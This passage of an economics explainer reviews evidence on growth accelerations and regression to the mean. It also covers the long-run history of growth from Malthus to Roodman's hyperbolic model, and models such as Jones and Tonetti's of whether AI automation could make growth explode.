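They found 83 episodes that began between 1957 and 1992. Of the 110 countries in the sample, 60 had at least one, and a typical country had about a one in four chance of starting one in any decade. The median increase in growth was 4 percentage points. The average was 4.7 points, enough to leave output almost 40 percent higher at the end of an episode than it would otherwise have been.

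The count depends heavily on how long an episode must last. It rises to 125 with five-year periods and falls to 37 with ten-year periods. The count also depends on the data. Hausmann and colleagues could check 53 episodes against a second set of national accounts, which did not confirm 13 of them. For Haiti after 1990, one source shows growth of 12.7 percent a year and the other shows output shrinking by 5 percent a year.

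### Could anyone have predicted them?

Hausmann and colleagues looked for events that might have set off the accelerations, allowing up to five years for each to take effect.

| Event | Accelerations that followed or came with the event | Events that led to an acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Economic reform | 14.5 percent | 18.8 percent |
| Change of political regime | 49.4 percent | 13.9 percent |
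| Large rise in export prices relative to import prices | 27.5 percent | 5.2 percent |

About half of growth accelerations followed political change, but most political changes did not lead to one. Combining the main causes of accelerations in one statistical model did little to help predict them. The model gave countries that were about to accelerate an average probability of 10 percent, compared with 7 percent for the whole sample.

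Investment typically rose by about 15 percent relative to the size of the economy during an acceleration, and exports and imports rose by similar proportions. Jones and Olken, in *The Anatomy of Start-Stop Growth*, also found that take-offs went with expanding trade, but they judged the role of investment negligible. (This is Benjamin Jones, not Charles Jones.)

### How many lasted?

Hausmann and colleagues had enough data to measure growth in the decade after 69 of the episodes. Output per person grew by at least 2 percent a year after 37 of them, which they call sustained. It grew more slowly than that after 16 and shrank after the other 16. Economic reform and moves towards democracy made sustained episodes more likely, while high export prices tended to produce booms that did not last.

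This definition of "sustained" is loose, because a country could slow from 8 percent growth to 2 percent and still qualify. The 47 episodes that began from growth below 2 percent are a better test of lasting change. In the decade after the boom, growth was back below 2 percent in 22 of them and at least 2 percent in the other 25, so roughly half of the accelerations from a slow start were followed by clearly better growth than before.

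The United States appears once on the list, for an acceleration in 1961 that counts as sustained, when growth rose from 0.9 to 3.9 percent a year. Much of this acceleration was the business cycle, because the country had just been through two recessions in four years, and its growth averaged only 2.5 percent a year over 1950–73. During the computer boom, output per person grew by only about 2.3 percent a year, which was too slow to pass the test.

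### Regression to the mean

A country that grows unusually fast in one decade usually grows much closer to the average in the next. Pritchett and Summers (2014), in *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean*, measured this by correlating countries' growth rates in one decade with their growth rates in a later one. A correlation of 1 would mean that the earlier rates predicted the later ones perfectly, and 0 would mean that they were no help in predicting them.

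| Decades compared | Correlation of growth rates |
|---|---|
| Next to each other | 0.24 to 0.36 |
| One decade in between | 0.08 to 0.28 |
| Two decades in between | −0.02 to 0.15 |

Even between neighbouring decades, past growth accounts for only 6 to 13 percent of the differences in later growth. The pattern gives a simple forecasting rule:

growth next decade = average growth + 0.3 × (growth this decade − average growth)

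If average growth is 2 percent and 0.3 of a country's gap from that average persists, a country growing at 7 percent should grow at about 3.5 percent in the next decade. Growth booms may persist somewhat more than slumps. If the share that persists is 0.44, the highest figure that Pritchett and Summers consider defensible, the forecast rises to 4.2 percent.

They also suggest that geography, culture and institutions mainly affect how rich a country becomes, rather than how fast it grows. These features change slowly, so if they determined a country's growth rate, that rate should change slowly too, but it doesn't.

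Pritchett and Summers also listed all 28 episodes in which output per person grew by more than 6 percent a year. The median length was nine years, although their method could not detect episodes shorter than eight years. Seven episodes were still under way when the data ended in 2010. Of the 21 that had finished, 19 were followed by slower growth and two by faster growth. The median growth rate afterwards was 2.1 percent.

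This helps explain the steady growth of rich countries. A forecast that extended Denmark's growth before the First World War, 1.9 percent a year, to 2010 would have been wrong by only about 1 percent. Pritchett and Summers point out that Denmark was already growing at close to the average rate, so predicting a return to the average would have given nearly the same answer. The accuracy of such a forecast is therefore no reason to expect a boom to continue.

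### South Korea and China

The two exceptions among the 21 finished episodes were South Korea in 1982 and China in 1991. The table shows growth in output per person, calculated from World Bank figures and rounded to the nearest percent.

| Decade | South Korea, percent a year | China, percent a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1960s | 7 | 2 |
| 1970s | 7 | 4 |
| 1980s | 9 | 8 |
| 1990s | 6 | 9 |
| 2000s | 4 | 10 |
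| 2010s | 2 | 6 |

South Korea grew by more than 6 percent a year for 29 years, from 1962 to 1991. China had done so for 33 years by 2010, longer than any other country in the data. Both were catching up from a very low starting point, and their growth sped up partway through. An observer in South Korea in 1990 or China in 2010 could have pointed to thirty years of evidence for permanently faster growth. South Korea's growth has since fallen to roughly the normal rate for a rich country.

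In 2014 Pritchett and Summers calculated that the forecasting rule implied Chinese growth of 5 percent a year from 2013 to 2023, down from a recent rate of nearly 10 percent. According to official figures, China grew about 5.5 percent a year. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) was also nearly right over a shorter period. It forecast growth of 6.5 percent a year for 2014–18, which Pritchett and Summers thought gave too much weight to recent growth. The rule is more useful for warning of a slowdown over the next decade or two than for predicting when a particular boom will end.

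### The base rates

| Kind of boom | Size | Length | Growth afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| US wave, Gordon's TFP figures | 1.4 points above the old rate | 50 years | 0.2 points above the old rate |
| US computer boom, output per hour | 1.1 points above the old rate | 8 years | 0.2 points below the old rate |
| National accelerations | median 4 points above the old rate | at least 8 years, by definition | at least 2 percent a year in 37 of 69 cases |
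| National growth above 6 percent | median rate of 6.9 percent | median 9 years | median 2.1 percent |

If AI added one percentage point to American growth for a decade, the effect would be about as large as that of the computer boom. An increase of four points for a decade would be normal for a growth acceleration in a developing country, but it would have no precedent in the modern record of the United States outside wartime and recoveries from slumps.

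On these rates alone, a forecaster should expect a boom to last about a decade and then fade. The wave of 1920 to 1970 shows that this is not a rule, because a forecaster who expected the gains from electricity to end by 1935 would have missed most of them.

### Why other countries are weak evidence about AI

Most of the countries in these samples were catching up with the technological frontier, and some gained mainly from higher oil prices. Their booms ended as they caught up, ran into political trouble or lost their export earnings. A boom driven by a new technology at the frontier could fade sooner, or last longer if people keep finding uses for it.

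Regression to the mean is also limited as a guide because it describes how a country's growth moves towards the average of all countries, and that average can change, as it did when world growth slowed after 1973. If AI raised growth everywhere at once, countries could still regress towards the mean as before, but the mean would be higher. Comparisons between countries in the same decade cannot show whether that will happen. The relevant evidence is the history of growth at the technological frontier, which includes only a few technologies, whose effects overlapped.

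## Has growth ever sped up and stayed faster?

Growth in output per person has clearly sped up and stayed faster only once. For centuries before 1700 it was close to zero, even in England. By the late nineteenth century, output per person in the United States, the new leading economy, was growing by nearly 2 percent a year, and its growth has stayed close to that rate since. Some economists see this change as a single step, while others see it as the latest stage of an acceleration that began before farming.

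### From 0.1 percent to nearly 2 percent

Britain has an unusually long run of figures because so many of its records survive. In 1086 William the Conqueror's officials recorded the value of English estates in the Domesday Book. Manor accounts begin around 1270, and later farm, trade and tax records continue the series. The first two growth rates in the table come from Broadberry (2022), *British Economic Growth and Development*, and the American rate comes from Maddison.

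| Economy and period | Output per person, percent a year | Years to double at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| England, 1086–1700 | 0.13 | about 530 |
| Great Britain, 1700–1870 | 0.48 | about 145 |
| United States, 1870–1913 | 1.8 | about 39 |

The estimate for 1086 is rough. To compare it with later years, Broadberry has to assume that prices did not change between 1086 and 1166. An earlier paper, *British economic growth*, puts growth from 1270 to 1700 at 0.20 percent a year. By either estimate, growth before 1700 was too slow for anyone to notice in a lifetime.

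Growth during the Industrial Revolution was slow too. Historians thought it was much faster until Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley lowered the estimates in the 1980s. Their revision implied that Britain was already richer in 1750 than historians had believed, so some of the growth must have come earlier. Broadberry's estimate of 0.48 percent is close to their figures.

England had also grown at this pace before. Output per person rose slightly faster in the half-century after the Black Death of 1348, and again in the half-century after 1650, than it did from the 1800s to the 1850s. But population fell in both earlier periods, which left more land and equipment for each person, and growth of that kind could not continue indefinitely. In the nineteenth century output per person rose while population was growing rapidly, and Britain had fewer and milder years of decline than before. Broadberry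 thinks avoiding these declines mattered more than historians had realised.

### How extra output became extra people

Thomas Malthus, an English clergyman and economist, argued in 1798 that population grows until it has used up any gain in living standards. The argument depends on land, which people cannot make more of. A simple version is:

y = A / p^s

Here y is output per person, A is technology, p is population and s is land's share of income. Suppose s is one third and farmers find methods that raise output per person by 10 percent. Better-fed families then raise more children, who share the same land, so output per person falls. It returns to its old level once population has grown by a third (1.1 cubed is about 1.33).

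World figures seem to fit this pattern. Between 10,000 BC and 1500, population rose from about 4 million to 425 million, while estimated output per person rose only from $400, an assumed subsistence level, to $566 a year in 1990 prices. In *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, Ashraf and Galor (2011) found that countries with better land and technology before 1500 had denser populations but not noticeably higher incomes.

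English wages give a more detailed test. Plagues halved the population between 1300 and 1450, and real wages rose. Population then recovered and wages fell. By 1630 England had almost exactly the same population and wages as in 1300. If productivity had grown in between, the same number of workers would have earned more. *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2025) therefore estimates that English productivity did not grow before 1600, then grew 2 percent a decade from 1600 to 1800 and 5 percent a decade from 1810 to 1860. The timing is still disputed, because an older series by the economic historian Gregory Clark shows productivity no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth.

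The Malthusian mechanism worked slowly. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that England took more than a century to regain half the population it had lost to a plague. Wages could therefore stay well above subsistence for generations, and a few centuries of modest productivity growth could produce a golden age that later faded.

Several changes ended the mechanism. Steam engines replaced energy from the land, such as firewood, so land became less important and extra people lowered wages by less. Technology also began to improve faster than population could grow, and incomes rose even though families were still large. Finally, birth rates fell. Economists link this to the rising value of parents' time and to the benefits of schooling, which led parents to have fewer children and spend more on each. Worldwide, women had about 5 children each in the early 1950s and about 2.5 in 2015–20. Most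 output growth now raises incomes instead of supporting more people.

### Kremer: more people, more ideas

Malthus's argument explains why people stayed poor, but not why population itself grew faster and faster. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, adds one assumption, that each person has the same chance of inventing something however many people there are. Twice as many people then produce twice as many inventions, and everyone can use them all. With r for inventiveness per person:

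growth rate of A = r p

If population always adjusts to keep y constant, it grows 1/s times as fast as technology:

growth rate of p = (r / s) p

The population's growth rate is therefore proportional to its size, which makes growth hyperbolic, with a feedback strength e of 1. Kremer tested this on population estimates that go back a million years, a few of which appear here.

| Year | World population, millions | Growth until the next estimate, percent a year |
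|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 BC | 0.125 | 0.0003 |
| 10,000 BC | 4 | 0.0045 |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.06 |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.25 |
| 1800 | 900 | 0.58 |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0 |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.8 |

Across 37 periods, each additional billion people was associated with population growth about half a percentage point faster. The fitted line passes almost exactly through zero, as the theory predicts. Population size accounts for 92 percent of the variation in population growth, or 62 percent when longer periods are given more weight.

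Two series that both rise over time will often correlate, so Kremer looked for a test that did not rely on trends over time. When the ice sheets melted around 10,000 BC, rising seas cut the Americas, Australia and Tasmania off from the Old World and from one another. If more people produce more ideas, the larger regions should have had more advanced technology when Europeans reconnected them after 1492.

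| Region | Land, million square km | People per square km around 1500 | Prediction of Kremer's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 (set to match) |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.06 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.02 to 0.07 | 0.03 |

Technology followed the same order as land area. The Aztecs and Maya had cities and elaborate calendars, mainland Australians lived by hunting and gathering, and Tasmanians lacked even the boomerang and had lost the ability to make bone tools. The last inhabitants of Flinders Island, which is smaller still, died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. The probability of the four surviving regions falling in this order by chance is 1 in 24.

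That is suggestive, but the regions also differed in climate and in the plants and animals that people could domesticate. To match the Old World's population density in 1500, Kremer has to assume that population affects growth about six times as strongly as it does in his regressions. Even then, his model predicts far too few people in the Americas. He attributes part of the mismatch to poor population figures and to differences in land.

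### Hanson's eras and Roodman's curve

The same history can also be read as long stretches of steady growth, with jumps to a faster rate between them. Hanson (1998), in *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes*, describes world output over two million years as a combination of three eras (hunting, farming and industry), each with its own steady growth rate. Output grew by a factor of a few hundred in each era, and about a hundred times faster than in the era before.

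In the figures that Roodman later assembled, world output took about 200,000 years to double before farming and about 1,600 years between 10,000 BC and 1500. It last doubled between 2000 and 2019. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, concluded that another era might begin within a century, with output doubling in days. He called the evidence for this weak, which is fair because the forecast extends a pattern seen in only two transitions.

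Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, instead fits one accelerating process to world output since 10,000 BC. David Roodman wrote the paper at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. With Y for world output, the model is roughly:

growth rate of Y = c Y^e + d + random shock

The constant d allows for steady decay or growth from other causes. The shocks have lasting effects because a plague that delays one invention also delays whatever would have followed from it. Roodman estimates e at 0.55, which is weaker feedback than Kremer's, but any value above zero eventually leads to a blow-up. Starting from output in 2019, the median blow-up year is 2047, with a 95 percent confidence range of 16 years either way. Other versions of the data give medians of 2041 and 2060.

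Roodman takes the infinite-output result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest and could surge or collapse. He doesn't expect output to become infinite. In his version of the standard growth model, every input, including people and ideas, grows through investment of output rather than at a fixed rate of its own, so steady growth almost never occurs.

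Recent growth has been much slower than the model implies. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), a plainer account of the same work, Roodman compares output at each date with simulations based only on earlier data. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than in at least 90 percent of the simulations, but at every date from 1990 onwards it was low compared with them.

The blow-up date has also moved. When Roodman used data only up to 2000, the median date was 2031, and adding 19 more years of data moved it 16 years later. On a smooth curve with the 2031 date and its corresponding exponent of about 0.6, world output would have risen about fivefold between 2000 and 2019, but it actually doubled.

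The model also fits output per person badly. In the median simulation that starts in 10,000 BC, output per person becomes infinite by 6600 BC. The smooth acceleration is therefore a pattern in total output, which for most of history depended almost entirely on population. It is a poor guide to living standards, which barely changed for thousands of years and then rose quickly.

### How good are the ancient figures?

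In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), the researcher Ben Garfinkel reviewed the evidence and found most figures for growth before modern times extremely unreliable. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all go back to one speculative paragraph in an older book. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who compiled many of the figures, jokingly admitted that they had occasionally "pulled numbers out of the sky."

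The income figures are even weaker. Roodman assumes an income of $400 a person for 10,000 BC and earlier, and fills gaps before 1500 by assuming that income rose in proportion to population. His series therefore shows world income falling slightly after the Black Death, even though wages in England rose. The economist Brad DeLong had estimated ancient incomes from population growth, using the relationship between the two in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Neither method can provide independent evidence of how income and population moved together.

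Errors in early population estimates can make a slowdown look like acceleration. In Kremer's data, population grew by 0.037 percent a year from 10,000 BC to AD 1 and by 0.061 percent a year from then to 1500. If the true population in AD 1 was 50 percent larger than his estimate, the rates become 0.042 and 0.034 percent, which means growth slowed. An error of that size is quite possible, since the HYDE database, which climate researchers use, gives an uncertainty of 75 percent either way for that date.

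Kremer partly answered this by arguing that random errors in population should hide a link between population and its growth rate, because an estimate that is too low makes the growth that follows look too high. McEvedy and Jones also seem to have believed that population rose in steps, so their guesses should not favour a smooth curve. Roodman tested his result by raising or lowering the oldest figures by a factor of up to 2.7, and the median blow-up date moved only to 2043 or 2050. But this mainly shows that the date depends on the modern figures, and it doesn't show that growth was accelerating before 1500.

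### Steps or a curve?

Garfinkel concludes that a single transition around the Industrial Revolution fits the evidence at least as well as a long hyperbolic trend. Before then, growth may have had spurts and setbacks but no trend. The nineteenth-century observations that stand out in Roodman's simulations also suggest a single transition.

Growth can rise gradually without any feedback. Suppose a tenth of an economy grows by 3 percent a year and the rest by 0.2 percent. Total growth starts at just under 0.5 percent. After a hundred years, the fast part makes up nearly two thirds of the economy and total growth has gradually risen to 2 percent, even though neither part has sped up. Total growth then levels off just below 3 percent.

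In the comments on the essay, the AI researcher Paul Christiano defended the curve. He thought the model with three separate eras fitted the data after 1500 terribly, even though it has more numbers to adjust and so ought to fit better. Those data are the best available and show growth rising over several centuries. He agreed that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 were too poor to settle the question.

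Roodman replied, also in the comments on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether e equals 1, although any e above zero leads to a blow-up. But he accepted that growth may rise in episodes, and that these may all be in the past. He also pointed out that extending Hanson's sequence of eras would lead to a blow-up too.

The theory behind the curve is less secure than it looks. Kremer showed that his argument still works if ideas get harder to find, in which case the strength of the feedback is:

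e = λ − s (1 − φ)

As in the semi-endogenous equation, λ allows for duplicated research and φ for the effect of past ideas on new ones. If λ is 1, φ is 0 and land's share s is one third, e is two thirds and growth accelerates. If φ is instead −2, roughly what Bloom and colleagues' figures for the modern American economy imply, e is zero and growth doesn't accelerate. But if land's share is only a tenth, e is 0.7 even with φ at −2, and growth accelerates. The case for acceleration therefore depends on how tightly land limited output in the distant past, and on whether ideas were as hard to find then as they are now.

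### When extra output stopped producing people

World growth has slowed since the 1960s, which the curve did not predict. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues extrapolated from 2,000 years of population estimates and announced, apparently as a joke, that population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Population growth instead peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and then fell by half. Growth in world output per person also fell by more than half after 1973.

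Those who expect acceleration to resume point to Kremer's account, in which ideas raise output, output supports more people, and more people have more ideas. Higher output stopped leading to more people when richer families began to have fewer children. In Kremer's fuller model, population growth falls for this reason once incomes are high enough. If machines could do research, extra output could again pay for more researchers, even without population growth. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?* notes that growth models typically predict explosive growth once capital can replace labour very effectively.

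This explains the slowdown in total output well, but it doesn't explain why growth at the frontier stayed steady. World population growth rose from about 0.8 percent a year in the late nineteenth century to 2 percent in the 1960s, so higher output was still leading to faster population growth. If more people meant faster progress, growth in American output per person should have risen markedly over that period. It rose only from 1.8 to 2.5 percent a year, and much of that increase was recovery from the Depression and the war. Perhaps most of the extra people lived in countries where few could do research, but American research effort rose much faster than population, and that did not produce a lasting acceleration either.

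### What a single transition can establish

Two percent a year is about fifteen times the English rate before 1700. Growth in living standards can therefore rise more than tenfold and stay there, so a forecaster cannot dismiss explosive growth just because it would be ten times the modern norm.

The adoption of farming may be a second case. Radiocarbon evidence collected by Garfinkel suggests that farming made population grow faster in several regions, at different times. But it seems to have produced more people without making them much richer, so it is a precedent only for faster growth in total output.

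That leaves one lasting rise in growth per person at the frontier, and no single country went through all of it. Britain's growth rose from about 0.1 to 0.5 percent a year, and the United States had taken the lead by the time the frontier was growing by nearly 2 percent. One event cannot show how likely another is, but this one shows that such a change can be slow. According to Kremer, growth in income per person rose from 0.5 to 2 percent a year over the nineteenth century, an average increase of 0.15 percentage points a decade.

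A new transition could be faster, since ideas and equipment now spread more quickly than they did in 1800. But even if the growth rate rose tenfold over the next century, by the same percentage each year, it would go from 2 percent to only about 2.5 percent in the first decade. Growth in American output per person has varied by more than that from one period to the next since 1870.

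## What would have to be true for AI to keep growth accelerating?

The feedback between output and ideas weakened as birth rates fell. AI could restore it, because output can pay for more chips and robots even if the population stops growing. Whether growth then keeps accelerating depends on how much work machines can do, how hard new ideas are to find, and how much the tasks that still need people limit everything else.

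### Machines that build machines

In Solow's model, extra capital brings diminishing returns. If capital earns a third of all income, 10 percent more capital raises output by only about 3 percent. If machines take over more tasks and capital's share rises to two thirds, the same 10 percent raises output by about 6.5 percent, which leaves more to invest in the next round of machines.

If machines did every task, diminishing returns would disappear. Output would then equal the capital stock, K, times the amount each unit of capital produces, B. Suppose people save a fifth of output and 5 percent of capital wears out each year:

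growth of capital = 0.2 B − 0.05

In an economy whose capital is worth 2.5 years of output, B (output per unit of capital) is 0.4 and capital grows by 3 percent a year. If machines produced twice as much, capital would grow by 11 percent a year. Growth is steady in both cases, so automating all production once would raise the growth rate, possibly by a lot, but would not make growth keep accelerating.

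For growth to accelerate, B has to keep rising. If it rises by 5 percent a year from 0.4, output grows by 8 percent a year at first and by about 21 percent a year after twenty years. Aghion and colleagues call this a Type I explosion, in which growth keeps accelerating but output never becomes infinite. For B to keep rising, someone or something has to keep inventing better machines.

### Machines that do research

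If machines also replace researchers, a second feedback loop begins. More output allows more machines, which produce more ideas, which raise output further. Aghion and colleagues show that this can lead to an explosion even if people still do some of the work in both production and research. Let α be capital's share in production, β its share in research, and φ the effect of past ideas on new ones, as in the semi-endogenous equation.

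A 1 percent improvement in technology eventually raises output by 1/(1 − α) percent, because higher output also pays for more capital. A 1 percent rise in capital eventually raises the stock of ideas by β/(1 − φ) percent. Going once round the loop multiplies these two effects, so in simplified form growth explodes if

β / [(1 − α)(1 − φ)] > 1

This is Kremer's condition for accelerating growth, with human labour in place of land as the input that output cannot buy more of.

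| Share of production done by capital, α | Share of research done by capital, β | φ | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | One half | −2 | 0.25 |
| One third | All | −2 | 0.5 |
| Two thirds | All | −2 | 1.0 |
| Four fifths | All | −2 | 1.7 |
| One third | All | 0 | 1.5 |

If φ is −2, roughly what Bloom and colleagues found for the American economy, then even if all research were automated, capital's share in production would have to rise from one third to more than two thirds for growth to keep accelerating. If φ were zero, automating all research would be enough by itself. If machines did all the work in both production and research, growth would explode no matter how hard ideas were to find.

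### Feedback between fields of research

The value of φ varies widely between fields. In computer chips it is about 0.8, so if research effort is not duplicated, 1 percent more research eventually improves the technology by 1/(1 − 0.8), or 5 percent. For the whole economy, the same calculation gives a third of a percent. AI research may be more like chips than like the economy-wide average.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model a network of research fields with two kinds of feedback. In the technological feedback, progress in one field makes research in others more productive. In the economic feedback, higher output pays for more research. They find that growth explodes if the two kinds of feedback together outweigh the diminishing returns to research.

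Feedbacks that are too weak separately to keep growth accelerating can be strong enough together. Suppose a 1 percent improvement in AI software makes AI researchers productive enough to improve it by another 0.8 percent. That leads to another 0.64 percent, and the improvements keep shrinking, adding up to 5 percent in total. Now suppose that 1 percent better software also leads to 0.5 percent better chips, and that 1 percent better chips lead to 0.5 percent better software. The route through chips adds 0.25 percent to the original 0.8 percent, so each 1 percent improvement in software leads to another 1.05 percent, and the gains grow from one round to the next.

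In the simulation by Davidson and colleagues, output becomes infinite within six years if AI does all software research and 5 percent of the work in other fields. Essential tasks that are hard to automate do not prevent this if AI takes over tasks fast enough.

These results depend on how strong the feedbacks are, which economists know little about. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists estimating the acceleration condition, with economic feedback included, as future work. It also calls for measurements of the return to research when the economy is not growing steadily.

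Historical growth rates may be a misleading guide to whether automated research would explode. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* points out that the simplest models rely on them. These rates come from a time when research effort grew slowly enough for people to learn how to divide up the work. If the number of AI researchers grew a thousandfold within a year or two, they might spend much of their time repeating one another's experiments or waiting for results.

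Even an explosion in AI research would speed up the whole economy only through the tasks that AI can do.

### The weak-links limit

The simplified condition above assumes an elasticity of substitution of one, which means enough of one task can make up for a shortage of another. If the elasticity is below one, every task is essential. For example, an airline with unlimited free booking software still needs aircraft, fuel and crews.

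To find the limit this sets, divide the economy into the tasks that AI takes over, with output X, and all the others, with output N. Total output is Y, and σ is the elasticity of substitution:

Y^ρ = a N^ρ + b X^ρ, where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

In a competitive economy, the share of spending that goes to the first group is s = b (X/Y)^ρ. The rest goes to the other tasks, so a N^ρ = (1 − s) Y^ρ.

Now let AI make the first group infinitely productive. Because σ is below one, ρ is negative, and X^ρ falls to zero as X grows. That leaves

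(new Y)^ρ = a N^ρ = (1 − s)(old Y)^ρ

and therefore

new Y / old Y = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply this formula to software, which accounts for about 2 percent of GDP. They also apply it to all the work a person could do remotely on a computer, which they estimate at half of labour income, or a third of GDP.

| Elasticity, σ | Gain from infinite software | Gain from infinite cognitive work |
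|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9 percent | 19 percent |
| 0.5 | 2 percent | 50 percent |
| 0.75 | 6 percent | output more than triples |
| 0.9 | 20 percent | output rises 38-fold |

The paper gives 18 percent for cognitive work at an elasticity of 0.3, but its formula gives 19. These gains are one-time increases in the level of output. If the 19 percent gain arrived evenly over ten years, it would add about 1.75 percentage points to annual growth during those years and nothing afterward.

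The formula holds the output of the other tasks fixed, so it leaves out the large benefit of programmers, accountants and lawyers moving into those tasks when AI replaces them. If they all moved and earned their old wages there, labour in the remaining human tasks would double, and at an elasticity of 0.3 the total gain would be about 48 percent instead of 19. More capital would raise it further. Many of these workers would be less productive as nurses or electricians, so the true gain is probably between 19 and 48 percent.

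The results depend heavily on the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which nobody has measured directly. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, based on estimates of how easily capital replaces labour, which range from about 0.3 to 0.7. They treat these as upper limits because the estimates also capture firms switching tasks from people to machines.

Computers' share of income in private business has fallen since 2000, from about 4.3 percent to 3.0 percent, even though computing power grew enormously. If firms could easily substitute computing for other inputs, they would have bought so much more of it that its share would have risen.

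### What automation contributed in the past

To forecast the effect of AI, Jones and Tonetti first measured the effect of automation on American private business from 1950 to 2023. In their model, either people or machines can do a task, and firms switch to machines when machines become cheaper. At the moment of the switch both cost the same, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. Productivity rises afterwards because the machine improves at the task much faster than a person would have.

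This leads to a simple equation:

TFP growth = general improvement + capital's share of income × machines' lead

Machines' lead is how much faster machines improve at their tasks than people do at theirs. General improvement covers people getting better at their tasks and everything else that raises productivity.

TFP grew by 1.2 percent a year over the period, and capital earned 35 percent of income. General improvement was at most −0.1 percent a year, and machines' lead was at least 3.6 percentage points. Nearly all TFP growth therefore came from machines improving at a growing share of tasks. The official figures count education separately, which makes the finding about people less surprising. A graduate today without a computer is probably not much better at writing essays or solving equations than one in 1950.

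How much of this growth was "due to automation" depends on when one stops counting. The share is zero if one counts only the moment of the switch to automation, and at least 87 percent if one counts all later improvements on tasks automated since 1950. In *Past Automation and Future AI*, a summary of a February talk by Jones and Tonetti, Balsinde (2026) puts the share at around half. The paper compares this to asking how much growth comes from new firms. The answer is nearly all of it if every firm founded since 1900 counts as new, but very little if a firm is new only in its first year.

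The weakest part of the calculation is the share of tasks automated. There are no official statistics on it, so Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far firms had automated each one by various dates. By these estimates, machines did 33 percent of tasks in private business in 1950, 55 percent in 1975, 72 percent in 2000 and 81 percent in 2023. About 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks therefore switched to machines each year.

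In their January draft, Jones and Tonetti called this use of ChatGPT the key "weak link" in their results. If the true automation rate was half as high, the lower bound on machines' lead drops from 3.6 points to 0.1, and most of the evidence that automation drove growth disappears.

### Two futures from one model

To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. Output funds research, research produces ideas, and ideas improve machines, which then take over more tasks in both production and research. They run the model with two sets of numbers. In one, automation continues as it has across private business. In the other, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry.

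| | Past patterns continue | Every industry becomes like computers |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' lead over people | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Human tasks automated each year, at the start | 1.7 percent | 4 percent |
| Growth at the start, in 2020 | 2.0 percent | 4.2 percent |
| Later growth | 2.5 percent by 2075 | 6.1 percent by 2030, 9.6 percent by 2040 |
| Strength of the feedback, Φ | 0.95 | 2.06 |

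Growth accelerates in both cases. In the first, it takes half a century to reach the average American growth rate of 1950 to 1973, and income per person in 2060 is only 13 percent higher than it would be with constant growth. In the second, income becomes infinite just before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

Φ measures the strength of the loop as the share of tasks done by people approaches zero without reaching it. In the first simulation, 1 percent more ideas eventually raises output per person by about 2.9 percent, and 1 percent more output eventually produces a third of a percent more ideas. Φ is the product of the two, 0.95. In the second simulation, 1 percent more ideas raises output per person by about 6.2 percent, because machines respond far more strongly, and Φ is just over 2.

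If Φ is below one, growth settles at a steady rate that depends on population growth, n:

long-run growth = Φ n / (1 − Φ)

With Φ at 0.95 and population growth of 1 percent, the economy approaches a growth rate of 19 percent a year. With Φ at 0.9, the rate is 9 percent. The model therefore allows extremely fast growth in the distant future even when growth doesn't explode, but the economy would take too long to get there for anyone alive today to see it.

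This long-run growth rate is also very uncertain. If the true automation rate were half of ChatGPT's estimate, the paper's approximate formula for Φ would give a value of about 0.6, and long-run growth would be a little over 1 percent.

If Φ is above one, growth is hyperbolic and the strength of the feedback, e, is roughly Φ − 1. With e at 1.06 and growth starting at 4.2 percent, output in the simple hyperbolic equation reaches infinity after 1/(1.06 × 0.042), or about 22 years. The full simulation takes nearly 40 years, because tasks done by humans limit output until machines do almost all of them.

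The dates in the second simulation already look too early. It starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2 percent, but American output per person grew by only 1.8 percent a year from 2019 to 2025. If a break with the past is coming, the simulation's timeline should start later than 2020.

The numbers also change from draft to draft, though the contrast between the two simulations remains. The projected gain in income by 2060 if past patterns continue was 19 percent in January and 13 percent in March. In slides from May, Jones put it at 15 percent and raised growth in the fast simulation to 7.3 percent in 2030 and 13.0 percent in 2040.

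### Why the paths look alike for decades

Jones and Tonetti run each simulation with three different endings, which depend on the last few tasks that people do:

- Machines eventually take over every task, and growth explodes.
- The share of tasks that people do keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, so the outcome depends on Φ.
- People always do 3 percent of tasks, and growth eventually falls to about 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which the model assumes people improve.

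If past patterns continue, the three paths for income are almost identical for 75 years. In 2023 people did about 19 percent of tasks. If 1.7 percent of the remaining tasks switch to machines each year, people will still be doing about 5 percent after 75 years. Whether machines can ever do the final 3 percent makes little difference up to that point, because people would be doing those tasks anyway.

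So even a long and accurate record of rising growth could not show whether growth would explode, settle down or fall to half a percent. Evidence about which tasks machines can do would be more useful. If robots learned to do electrical repairs and care for confused elderly patients in ordinary homes, it would seem much less likely that some tasks will always need people, even if GDP had barely moved.

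### Could the weak links disappear faster?

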